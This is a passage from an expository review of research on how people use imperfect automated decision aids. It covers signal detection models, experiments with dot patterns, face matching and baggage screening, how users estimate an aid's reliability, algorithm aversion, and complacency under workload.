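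When a person and an aid differ greatly in ability, even the best use of the aid improves little on the better of the two alone. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an aid that each have a d' of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the aid's d' is 2 and the person's is still 1, they can reach at most 2.06. If the aid's is only 0.5, they can reach at most 1.08.

Giving the aid the wrong weight can easily do more harm than this. Suppose a user with a d' of 2 has an aid with a d' of 1. With the ideal adjustment, she is right 86% of the time, compared with 84% without the aid. If she adjusts her criterion three times as far as she should, she is right only 81% of the time. If she gives the aid too little weight, her accuracy falls to 84% at worst. When the aid is stronger than its user, giving it too little weight is the more harmful mistake.

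### Judging dot patterns with a 93% aid

Bartlett and McCarley's experiments used images made of blue and orange dots. In each image, 52% of the dots, on average, were one colour, and participants had to decide which. As a cover story, they were asked to imagine they were geologists sorting a mineral. The participants were young adults recruited at Flinders University in Australia, 40 in the first experiment, 37 in the second and 36 in the third. After practice, each judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid whose d' was 3. The aid's answer appeared before the image, and participants were told that it was right 93% of the time. After every image, they learned whether they had been right.

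In the first and third experiments, but not the second, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. In the third, participants gained five points for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one.

The results hardly differed. The aid raised participants' accuracy from about 84% to about 90%, but they could have scored 93% by always pressing the button for the aid's colour without looking at the image.

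Across Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments, participants' sensitivity (d') with the aid was 1.00 below what optimal weighting would have given them and 0.69 below the contingent criterion model with ideal settings. It was also 0.29 below the d' of the participant or the aid alone, whichever was better. Only coin flipping would have been clearly worse, by 0.27. Probability matching came closest, with a d' 0.11 above the participants', and Bartlett and McCarley suggest designers could use it to predict roughly how well people will do with a planned aid.

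Probability matching does not describe what the participants did, because a probability matcher goes along with the aid in nearly every disagreement and these participants overrode it much more often. Their criteria moved even less than coin flipping would imply, yet they scored higher than coin flippers, which suggests that they were better than chance at choosing which of the aid's answers to reject. These estimates are rough because the aid made only about seven errors per person.

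When Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent criterion model to the data with its parameters left free, they found that participants had shifted their criteria in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The average criterion was 0.54 below neutral after one answer from the aid and 0.60 above neutral after the other, compared with an ideal of 1.19 in each direction.

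Users who move their criterion half the ideal distance get most of the benefit of moving it all the way. A user with a d' of 2 is right 84.1% of the time with no adjustment, 93.0% with half the ideal adjustment and 94.9% with the full one. However, 93.0% is no better than the aid alone. The participants did worse still, at 90%, presumably because they differed in how far they moved their criteria, and those who barely moved them lost far more accuracy than others gained by moving them further.

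Adjusting too little does less harm when the aid is only as accurate as its user. If both have a d' of 2, each is right 84.1% of the time alone. With the aid, the user is right 89.0% of the time after making half the ideal adjustment, and 90.3% after making all of it. This may help explain why, in the experiment described earlier with law school test questions, people working with an equally accurate aid did better than either the people or the aid alone.

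### Too small an adjustment, or occasional surrender

Another account fitted the dot experiments equally well. In it, people do not weigh the aid's answer. When they disagree with the aid, they give way at random on some fraction of trials, and this fraction differs from person to person. They would therefore override the aid as often when they are unsure as when they are confident, whereas people who shift their criterion would override it when their own evidence is strong.

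Bartlett and McCarley preferred the shifting criterion because the rival account fitted best when the fraction varied evenly across people from zero to one, and they thought people would probably share some common tendency. This argument is weak because people differ widely in their willingness to use machines.

Later experiments favoured a combination of strategies. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) gave participants sets of numerical readings and asked them to judge whether each set came from a signal or from noise. Some participants had an easier version, in which the two kinds of reading lay further apart. In the best-fitting model, people either shifted their criterion or accepted the aid's answer on each trial, at random. If this model is right, people give the aid's answer too little weight on some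 trials and accept it without weighing it on others. The second fault doesn't lower scores much when the aid is much better than its user, because accepting all its answers comes close to the best possible score.

### Unused information about the strength of evidence

In the first and third dot experiments, participants who saw the aid's strength ratings improved no more than those who did not, although the ratings should have been very useful. Under the rule that generated them, a rating of 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid was right, while a rating of 0.2 meant odds of less than 2 to 1. A participant could have accepted the aid's answer when the rating was high and relied on her own judgment when it was low.

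Bartlett and McCarley thought it unlikely that the calculation was too difficult, because weighting both sets of evidence equally would have been nearly as good as weighting them perfectly, and people can approximate such averages. They suggested that participants were avoiding the effort of reading and remembering a number on every trial. Another possibility is that the numbers meant little to them. Participants were told that a higher rating meant a more reliable answer, but not how much more reliable. That cannot be the whole explanation, though, because *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) reports that performance stayed well below the ideal when the ratings took other forms, including verbal ones.

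### An old habit that predates machines

Long before anyone tested modern aids, psychologists had found that people performing detection tasks without an aid change their criteria too little when signals become more common or when one kind of error has worse consequences. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", and Meyer and Kuchar list examples from factory inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection. People who give little weight to a good aid therefore do not necessarily distrust machines.

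The same review describes three experiments by Ingleby (1974) in which participants listened for a faint sound while a light indicated whether it was likely. They mostly gave the light too little weight, but when it was very reliable they seemed to stop attending to the sound, even though they could have been more accurate by listening alone than by following the light. The review also describes simulated production tasks in which participants gave informative warnings too little weight but continued to respond to warnings unrelated to the state of the system (Maltz and Meyer, 2001; Meyer, 2001).

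People seem to adjust their reliance on aids over too narrow a range, so they underuse good aids and rely to some extent on worthless ones.

### X-ray images and faces

Experimenters can control everything about dot patterns, but sorting them is unlike most real jobs. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley therefore ran three experiments with simulated baggage X-rays, reported in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021). Participants looked for a knife, with or without an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance with the aid was closest to the coin-flipping strategy, which is considerably worse than with the dots. This held when the researchers changed how common knives were, how predictable the target was and when the aid's answer appeared.

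Face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, gave similar results. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five online experiments with British volunteers. Each volunteer judged 84 pairs alone, then another 84 either alone or with an aid. The aid's answers came from a real face recognition program that had judged every pair correctly, so the researchers added errors, in most experiments on the pairs where the program had come closest to a mistake. Volunteers who had no aid in the second half did not improve.

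*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports a related experiment with 160 participants, a different set of faces and an aid that was right 95% of the time. The table shows how much the aid raised people's accuracy, as a percentage of the gap between their unaided accuracy and the aid's. Someone who settled disagreements with the aid by coin flip would close 50% of the gap, and someone who always accepted its answer would close 100%.

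| Task | Alone | With the aid | Aid alone | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots (three experiments) | 84% | 90% | 93% | about two thirds |
| Faces, yes-or-no answers | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% | 36% |
| Faces, answers with similarity scores | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% | 49% |
| Faces, volunteers knew the aid's accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% | 45% |
| Faces, volunteers did not know it | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% | 37% |
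| Faces, experiment of 2024 | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% | 71% |

In the four rows from the 2022 experiments, volunteers did no better than they would have by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reached much the same conclusion when they applied the rules from the dot experiments to these data. Probability matching, which had predicted performance with the dots quite well, predicted a score of about 97% for volunteers with the 97.6% aid, but they scored 83.5%. Designers would be unwise to use that rule to predict performance on tasks other than the one in which it worked.

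Neither the similarity scores nor knowledge of the aid's accuracy reliably changed how much the volunteers improved. An aid that was right only 55% of the time neither helped nor harmed them, even when they did not know its accuracy. They had evidently noticed some sign of its poor quality, perhaps its mistakes on pairs they found easy.

The 2024 experiment is evidence against the natural explanation for these findings, that people overrate their own ability. After judging the first faces alone, participants estimated that they had been right 64% of the time, but the true figure was 82%. They estimated the aid's accuracy at 88%. Given these estimates, they should have accepted nearly all of its advice. Yet they expected to score only 81.5% with its help, and just 12 of the 160 thought they would be more accurate than the aid. They may have been modest about their general ability but still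 felt sure about particular pairs of faces.

Participants who said beforehand that they trusted the aid improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the 30 who said they did not. Those who trusted the aid more than they trusted themselves also tended to gain more. Even so, the trusting group did worse than the aid alone. Because participants were not assigned to trust the aid, the comparison cannot establish that trust caused the improvement.

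### Better aids and harder tasks

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020), Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Participants performed better with the 85% and 96% aids than they did alone, but the 60% aid gave them no benefit. However, they came close to making the best possible use of the 60% aid, while falling far short of the best possible use of the other two.

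People come closer to the best use of poor aids than of good ones mostly because ignoring a poor aid loses little accuracy. Compared with ideal use, a user with a d' of 2 loses half a percentage point of accuracy by ignoring a 60% accurate aid, 6.5 points by ignoring an 85% aid, and 12.5 points by ignoring a 96% aid. Someone who habitually gives aids too little weight will therefore score close to the ideal with the 60% aid. Her score is not evidence that she has worked out how accurate the aid is.

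Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid in *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants. Performance with the aid was below the ideal in every condition, and furthest below when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They concluded that people do not increase their reliance enough when an aid improves or the task gets harder.

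The contingent criterion model explains why difficulty has this effect. The ideal distance of a user's criterion from neutral is the logarithm of β divided by her d', so a user with weaker evidence of her own needs a larger adjustment. With the 93% aid, the ideal distance is 1.32 for a user with a d' of 2 and 2.64 for a user with a d' of 1. Suppose both move their criteria by 0.57, about the average in the dot experiments. The first user is right 92.3% of the time, 2.5 points below what she would achieve with ideal use. The second is right 83.2% of the time, 10 points below. Her own evidence adds almost nothing, since even ideal use would put her at 93.3%, the same as the aid. Adjusting too little therefore reduces accuracy most for the people who most need a good aid.

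Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied speed as well as accuracy in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. They asked 36 Taiwanese students to sort shapes into circles and ellipses with an aid that was right 82% of the time, an aid that was right 50% of the time, or no aid. With only two categories, the 50% aid gave no information, but students responded more slowly with it than with no aid. When the aid's advice was right, they generally processed the shapes about as efficiently as they did alone, though the aid's benefits were clearer on difficult shapes. In a second experiment, aids of different reliability appeared in random order, and reliability made less difference.

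That work provides little evidence about misuse. The researchers excluded four students who were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong, reasoning that they were not engaging with the task. Those students may instead have been the ones who followed the aid most.

### When person and aid share the same evidence

All of the ideal scores so far rest on the assumption that a person and an aid make independent errors. Their errors were independent by design in the dot experiments. A random number generator produced the aid's evidence from the correct colour, without using the appearance of the particular image, so an image that misled a participant was no more likely than any other to come with a wrong answer from the aid.

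Real aids usually examine the same image as their users. If the random variation in the two sets of evidence has a correlation of *r*, optimal weighting gives

d' = √[(d'h² + d'a² − 2*r* d'h d'a)/(1 − *r*²)]

For a person with a d' of 2 and an aid with a d' of 3, the best possible combined d' falls from 3.61 when *r* is zero to 3.21 when it is 0.3 and 3.06 when it is 0.5. When *r* is two thirds, the combined d' is 3.00, the same as the aid's alone, so the person adds nothing. Meyer and Kuchar therefore warn that their own upper limit is probably too high for most real aids.

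In the face matching experiments, Carragher and Hancock compared the recognition program's similarity score for each pair with the share of people who judged that pair correctly. The correlation was 0.56 for pictures of the same person and −0.27 for pictures of different people, so pairs that were difficult for the program also tended to be difficult for people. A benchmark that assumes people and the program make errors independently will exaggerate how far these volunteers fell short of the best use of the program.

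People can match an aid's accuracy by accepting all its answers, whether or not they make the same mistakes as the aid, so overlapping mistakes do not excuse their failure to match it. The finding that people using an aid do worse than the aid alone is therefore the most reliable result in this research. How far they fall short of the theoretical optimum is less certain.

In their last experiment, Carragher and Hancock tried to make the volunteers' task as favourable as possible. One version of the aid was wrong on eight of 84 pairs, and more than 89% of people judge those eight correctly without help. A user who questioned the aid only on those pairs could have scored about 99%. Although most volunteers could probably have judged these pairs correctly on their own, they often failed to correct the aid's errors and also rejected many of its right answers, so they scored below the aid's 90.5%.

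### Campus volunteers and professionals

Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online, who worked with an unfamiliar aid for less than an hour and had nothing at stake beyond a small payment. Professionals might do better because they have more practice and more reason to care, but they might also be more used to relying on themselves.

Experience seems to help less in face matching than one would expect. Carragher and Hancock cite a study by White and colleagues (2014) in which passport officers were no more accurate on average than untrained people, though individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. In another study by White and colleagues (2015), a recognition program searched a large database for the eight faces most similar to a photograph. Officers who used such software in their daily work chose wrongly more than half the time, and so did students. Choosing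 among eight candidates is harder than accepting or rejecting one answer, so this error rate does not apply directly to aids that give a single answer, but there is no reason here to assume that officers are much better than students at using these programs.

X-ray screening is different because training clearly improves performance. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports an average d' of 2.31 for certified screeners and 1.32 for novices. An aid improved detection among the novices but not among the screeners, although the difference between the groups' gains was not quite statistically reliable. If the aid was much weaker than the screeners, they had little to gain from it and were right to give it little weight, but if it was stronger, they missed a chance to improve their detection.

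Real checkpoints also differ from the laboratory in how rare threats are and how serious it is to miss one, so screeners should use different criteria from people judging dots. But in the contingent criterion model, which has one criterion for when the aid reports a threat and another for when it doesn't, rarity and the seriousness of a miss move both criteria in the same direction and leave the ideal difference between them unchanged. These factors alone therefore cannot justify separating the two criteria by only half the ideal amount.

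The direct evidence on working screeners fits the pattern from the campus experiments fairly well. The screeners described earlier ignored about half of the true alarms from a false-alarm-prone aid when the targets were difficult, which is when they were least able to spot the targets themselves and should have given the aid the most weight.

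## Judging an aid's reliability from chance outcomes

How much weight an aid's answer deserves depends on the aid's reliability. Bartlett and McCarley told their participants that the aid was right 93% of the time. Many users outside the laboratory have no such figure, or have one measured under other conditions. They must judge the aid from the cases they have seen, and a few dozen cases provide little evidence of its reliability.

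### What a short record can show

An aid that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting its first ten cases all right. An aid that is right 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of making at least one error in its first ten cases. Suppose a user knows she has one of these aids and at first considers each equally likely. The table shows what she could conclude after ten cases.

| Errors in ten cases | How often this happens with the 95% aid | With the 80% aid | Probability that she has the 95% aid |
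|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 11% | 85% |
| 1 | 32% | 27% | 54% |
| 2 | 7% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 1% | 20% | 5% |

One error in ten leaves her almost where she started, although she should overrule the 95% aid much more sparingly than the 80% aid.

Finer distinctions require many more cases. Suppose a seller claims that an aid is 95% reliable, and a user wants to find out whether the true figure is only 90%. If she accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim and wants an 80% chance of detecting a false one, she needs about 150 cases with known outcomes. If she has no figure for either of two aids with these reliabilities, she needs about 340 cases with each to compare them.

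An airport officer can learn how often screening software catches threats only from bags that contain one. Telling a 95% catch rate from a 90% rate takes about 150 such bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, the officer would need about 15,000 bags, and someone would have to establish what was in all of them.

An aid can also become less reliable without its users being told. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used aids whose reliability started at 75% or 90% and then fell by 0%, 5% or 10%. It examines whether they had reported a change after 20 to 100 trials. Even someone who kept perfect records would often miss drops of this size. Consider a person who knows that the aid used to be right 90% of the time, counts every error, and reports a drop only when a count that high would occur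 less than 5% of the time if reliability had not changed. If reliability has fallen to 85%, she has a 17% chance of reporting it after 20 cases and a 43% chance after 100. If it has fallen to 80%, her chances are 37% and 87%. A drop from 75% to 70% is harder to detect than one from 90% to 85%, with a chance of about 29% after 100 cases, because a less reliable aid's error count varies more by chance.

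### Outcomes that mislead or never arrive

Good advice about the future can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a program always recommends a treatment that works for 80% of patients over one that works for 60%. Its advice is right every time, but the treatment still fails for one patient in five. A doctor who always follows the advice sees these failures but not the larger number that the other treatment would have produced.

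People tend to judge a decision by its result even when they know what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988) named this tendency in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. Their participants read about risky choices, some medical, and rated the thinking behind the same choice more highly when it turned out well.

A bad result is some evidence against an aid if the user does not know how good its advice is. If one treatment fails twice as often as another, a single failure doubles the odds that the user has a program that always picks the worse treatment rather than one that always picks the better. This is weak evidence, and the user is biased if she gives it more weight than that, or any weight once she knows how often each treatment fails.

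In many cases users never learn the outcome, and the outcomes they do learn are a skewed sample. An airport security officer who opens every bag that sets off the alarm and passes the rest will discover the false alarms but not the threats the aid missed. The aid will therefore seem to her to be right every time it doesn't sound an alarm, even if it often misses threats.

A user who doesn't learn the outcomes may judge an aid by her own answers. Suppose she is right on 84% of yes-or-no cases, the aid is right on 93%, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 79% of cases. If she counts every disagreement as the aid's error, she will think it is right only 79% of the time, although it is right in 72% of their disagreements. An aid that was always right would seem to her to be right 84% of the time, while one that made exactly the same mistakes as she did would seem perfect.

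### How estimates follow experience

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in users' estimates. Estimates may not vary with an aid's actual reliability, or they may vary with it but still end up too high or too low.

Both problems appear when an aid's reliability changes. Participants in *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability* classified ships with the help of an aid. In one experiment, the aid's reliability switched between high and low. In another, it dropped by varying amounts and then recovered. Participants' estimates of the aid's reliability were inaccurate at first, and a period of poor advice lowered their later estimates.

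A user's estimate of an aid's reliability will inevitably lag behind changes in it. Suppose that after each case a user moves her estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards 100% if the aid was right, or towards 0% if it was wrong. With a fraction of one tenth, her estimate will cover half of any change in reliability within about seven cases. But if the aid's reliability stays at 90%, her estimate will keep fluctuating, typically by about seven percentage points in either direction. A fraction of one fiftieth reduces the fluctuation to three points, but she will then need about 34 cases to cover half of a change. If she does not know whether the aid's reliability is stable, she cannot choose a fraction that avoids both slow adjustment and fluctuation.

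False information about an aid's reliability may matter less than expected, at least when users see results. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) in which participants ran a simulated warehouse with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Some had read an accurate description of the aid, while others had read one that made it sound better or worse than it was. Over two or four days, participants increasingly followed the aid's alarms and trusted that nothing was wrong when there was no alarm, and the false descriptions had no effect on either tendency. Days of practice gave these participants a chance to correct false beliefs, which users who rarely learn the outcome don't have.

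### Why errors should count for more than successes

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants looked at a series of images and then tried, in 40 trials, to pick out the ones they had seen. In each trial they answered, received the aid's recommendation and answered again. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

When an aid is usually right, a user who updates correctly will lose more trust after an error than she gains after a success, because she expects success and learns little from it. This asymmetry is therefore not necessarily an overreaction. If she is trying to tell whether an aid is right 95% or 80% of the time, an error is four times as likely from the weaker aid, while a success is only about 1.2 times as likely from the stronger one, so it takes about eight successes to offset one error.

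The more cases a user has seen, the less a single error should lower her estimate of the aid's reliability. If she estimates it at 90% because the aid got 18 of 20 cases right, an error should lower her estimate to 86%, while a success would have raised it by only half a point. If her estimate of 90% is based on 200 cases, an error should lower it by less than half a point. A large drop in trust after one error is therefore reasonable for a new user but hard to justify for an experienced one, unless she has reason to think the aid has changed.

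### What users do as reliability rises

People's estimates of an aid's reliability matter because people act on them. Schuler combined 22 studies, published between 1996 and 2021, in which people used a yes-or-no aid for one task while doing another. Where the studies allowed it, he separated cases where people followed the aid without checking from cases where they checked its answer first.

People acted on alarms without checking about 7.4 percentage points more often for each ten-point increase in positive predictive value (a slope of .74), and trusted silence without checking about 8.9 points more often for each ten-point increase in negative predictive value (.89). The difference between these slopes could easily be due to chance. People checked less as predictive value rose, with slopes of −.52 for alarms and −.90 for silence, but these estimates come from only three articles for alarms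 and two for silence.

According to the fitted lines, people were more likely to follow an alarm than to check it once alarms were right about 70% of the time. For silence, the figure was about 60%. Schuler considered these thresholds appropriate, partly because Wickens and Dixon (2007) had estimated that an aid becomes worth having at about 70% reliability. The agreement between these figures means little, because whether a check is worthwhile depends on how demanding it is and how serious an error would be, so no single threshold could have been right for all 22 studies.

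His data also include studies that recorded only whether people ended up agreeing with the aid. He warns that this measure can rise with reliability simply because people who can see the right answer will agree more often with an aid that is right more often.

### Adjustment from trial to trial

The combined studies mostly report averages over a whole session, which hide any learning. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* (2023), followed 41 students through 100 ten-second trials. Each student had to keep a drifting circle centred on a screen and report whether any of four photographs showed a person. An aid announced "danger" or "safe". The students could check the aid by switching to the photographs, but then could not see the circle. They learned the result after every trial.

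The aid was right 70% of the time when it raised an alarm and 84% of the time when it did not. Between the first and last quarters of the session, the average share of alarms that students followed without checking rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of silences they trusted without checking rose from 44% to 65%. Both averages were approaching the aid's predictive values, as if the students were matching probabilities.

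In the last quarter, students followed an average of 54% of alarms unchecked, but that average could fairly describe only ten of them. Another 16 followed more than 90% of alarms unchecked, and 15 followed fewer than 10%. Schuler and Yang classed the 15 as extreme cases of disuse, but that label may be wrong, because a student who checked every alarm would also have followed none of them unchecked.

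Schuler's later experiment, with 125 students and much the same task, counted the two kinds of behaviour separately. All five groups had a detector with an 80% hit rate and a 40% false alarm rate, but the share of trials with a threat ranged from 10% to 50% across the groups, so the predictive values differed. Nobody told the students these values. The table compares the first and last quarters of the session.

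| Alarm is right | Alarms followed unchecked | Alarms ignored unchecked | Silence is right | Silence trusted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 96% | 47% → 66% |
| 33% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 92% | 42% → 62% |
| 46% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 87% | 17% → 33% |
| 57% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 82% | 45% → 61% |
| 67% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 75% | 29% → 40% |

In the three groups with the best alarms, no student ignored nearly all of them, but 28 of the 75 students were still checking nearly all of them at the end. Most of what looked like disuse in the earlier experiment may therefore have been checking.

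To judge whether these changes were improvements, Schuler used a rule from his adviser, Jessie Yang. Let *g* be what a right answer gains over a wrong one, *c* the cost of a check, and *q* the probability that an alarm is right. Checking beats following the alarm unchecked if (1 − *q*)*g* > *c*, and beats ignoring it if *qg* > *c*. A right answer was worth up to five points, and students scored on average 3.97 fewer points for tracking on trials where they checked. Checking could then be best only if *q* were both below 21% and above 79%, which is impossible. The best policy was to follow every alarm if more than half were right and otherwise to ignore them all. (The cost is a rough estimate, because students chose when to check, and those who checked most may also have been worse at tracking.)

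Four of the five groups moved towards this policy. The other group, whose alarms were right 46% of the time, should have ignored them but followed more of them as the session went on. Their mistake is understandable, because they received 52 alarms, and reliably distinguishing 46% from 50% would take more than 900. Always following the alarms would also have lost them only 0.4 points per alarm compared with always ignoring them.

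All the groups were still far from the ideal at the end, mainly because they kept checking. Their behaviour was still changing in the last quarter, so a longer session might have brought them closer. In another experiment, students who knew the likelihoods adjusted slightly faster.

The students also rated their trust in the aid after each trial, and the average rating hardly changed during the session even though their behaviour did. Individual changes may have cancelled out. Each rating also covered both alarms and silence, so a student who had learned to ignore alarms but rely on silence could not show that in the rating.

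### Abandoning an aid after seeing it err

Schuler's students adjusted gradually, but other experiments have found that people give up on good aids. In the camouflaged-soldier studies, most students preferred to be paid for their own answers even after learning that the detector had done far better. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite an experiment by Moes and colleagues (1999) in which 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. Those students had enough evidence to judge the aid. If a student made 40 errors and the aid made 20, the difference would probably not be due to luck. When asked to justify such choices, nearly a quarter of participants in one of the soldier experiments said they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves.

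*The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) reports three later experiments, using the same kind of slides, on how this distrust arose. Students initially thought the detector was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found a similar pattern in forecasting and called it algorithm aversion. Participants could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, which in most experiments were their own. The forecasts were of business students' performance or the number of air passengers in different American states. Participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

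Other experiments, by contrast, found a preference for algorithmic advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then revise it after receiving advice. Participants moved further towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm than if they thought it came from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did.

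These findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants usually compared an algorithm with other people and had not seen it fail, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who turned against the model had seen its errors and usually compared it with themselves. People seem to have high expectations of an algorithm they have not tried, lose confidence in it when it errs, and favour their own judgement over most advice.

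People can underuse advice from other people as well as from machines. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. The participants made too little use of both. Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe (2002) also found a bias towards self-reliance in three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but they were more likely to neglect the automated ones.

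A newer online forecasting experiment by Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) supports the role of visible errors. Participants showed no general aversion to algorithmic advice. They relied on an algorithm less than on a human adviser only after they had become familiar with it and seen it err. Seeing the algorithm improve over time offset this effect, which is sensible if the algorithm really does improve, since its old errors are then less useful for predicting its next answer.

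People do not always react so strongly. Dzindolet and colleagues describe work by Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) in which participants ran a simulated orange juice plant and could control each of its three subsystems manually or automatically. One subsystem failed from time to time. Participants had strong individual preferences for manual or automatic control and rarely changed their choice within a session, even after a failure. Habit can therefore keep people using a machine that has failed or stop them from trying one that works.

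### When a single error should change what a user does

An error can justify a lower estimate of an aid's accuracy without justifying a change in behaviour. For example, a user who is right 80% of the time on her own might estimate an aid's accuracy at 90% after 20 cases. If the aid then makes an error, her estimate falls to 86%, which is still higher than her own accuracy. If she must choose between always following the aid and always ignoring it, she should keep following it until it has made three errors in a row.

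Someone who expected a nearly perfect machine is right to be disappointed by its first error, and if she loses more confidence in it than she would in a person, that may simply reflect her higher expectations. But she can't tell from her disappointment which of the two will do better next time. She has to compare the aid's errors with those of the alternative, which is usually herself. Participants who abandoned a superior model after seeing it err went wrong in this comparison.

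If the aid had been right in 180 of 200 past cases, then by the same arithmetic she should keep following it through 25 consecutive errors. That would be unreasonable, because such a run is far more likely to come from a broken aid than from one that is still right 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that reliability stays the same. A user with reason to doubt this, perhaps after a software update or a move to a new site, should give recent errors much more weight. An error after a long faultless run can also be a reason for doubt.

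Some errors are also stronger evidence than others that an aid is faulty. In an invented example, a sound aid errs on 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, while a faulty aid errs on 20% and 30%. An error on a hard case then multiplies the odds that the aid is faulty by 1.5, while an error on an easy case multiplies them by 20. A user who loses confidence after an absurd mistake may therefore be reasoning well, provided the case would have been easy for a sound aid, since cases that are easy for people can be hard for machines.

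Knowing why an aid made an error can help a user judge which of its other answers to doubt. If a contrast detector has mistaken a shadow for a soldier, she has reason to doubt its next alarm on a slide full of shadows but little reason to doubt an alarm on open ground. If she cannot tell why the aid failed and its answers are easy to check, she can check the next few. She loses much less by checking than by giving up a good aid, and the results will help her tell whether the error was bad luck or a fault in the aid.

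## Experiments on workload and divided attention

Checking an aid's answer takes time that a busy user may need for another task. Suppose an error causes a loss of 100, the aid errs in 5% of cases, and a check catches 80% of its errors. A check then prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4. It is worthwhile if the time and effort it takes amount to a loss of 3, but not if a second task raises that loss to 6 because the user has to neglect that task while checking.

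If someone using the aid stops checking its answers, uncorrected errors rise from 1% of cases to 5%. But when she also has a second task to do, checking every case results in a loss of 7 per case, 6 from the check and 1 from the errors it misses, while accepting every answer results in a loss of 5. Checking less under load can therefore be rational, even if it looks careless to someone who sees only the errors.

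A heavier workload can also make each check less useful. If a hurried check catches only half of the aid's errors, it is worth 2.5, which is less than even the original cost of 3.

We can use the same arithmetic to define complacency as checking less often than the aid's reliability and the stakes warrant. A user who wrongly believes the aid errs in only 2% of cases will value a check at 1.6, so she will stop checking even when she has nothing else to do, and will lose 5 per case instead of 4.

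A user who knows where errors are likely can do better than checking everything or nothing. Suppose the aid errs on 2% of ordinary cases and 14% of difficult ones, and a quarter of cases are difficult, so that it still errs on 5% overall. A check prevents an average loss of 1.6 on an ordinary case and 11.2 on a difficult one. If the busy user checks only the difficult cases and loses 6 on each check, her average loss is 3.7 per case, which is less than if she checked every case and lost only 3 on each check.

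### Monitoring alone and alongside other tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the experiments that made complacency a research topic. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They steered by hand, managed fuel and monitored an automatic routine that was supposed to detect system malfunctions. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

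After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed the routine's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied.

Other tasks may have mattered because checking the system display meant looking away from them. This does not so easily explain why constant reliability mattered, since both groups had to look away from the same tasks. The routine that always worked poorly also failed more often than the variable one, which worked poorly only half the time, so its users had more reason to check. Yet Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the poor detection to constant reliability, not high reliability. Perhaps the changes in the variable routine kept reminding people that it could fail.

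Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that missed failures alone do not prove complacency. Even someone who divides her attention optimally among several instruments will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often she should look at each instrument and then find that she looks less often.

Their objection matters most for very reliable aids. In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system handled 87%, 98% or 99.7% of the failures on several displays. The more reliable the system was, the fewer of its misses participants caught. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) cite this result as evidence that people adapt badly to highly reliable alarms, but add that other studies found nearly ideal adaptation. They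 also criticise most of this work for scoring people separately from the machine, when the two do the job together.

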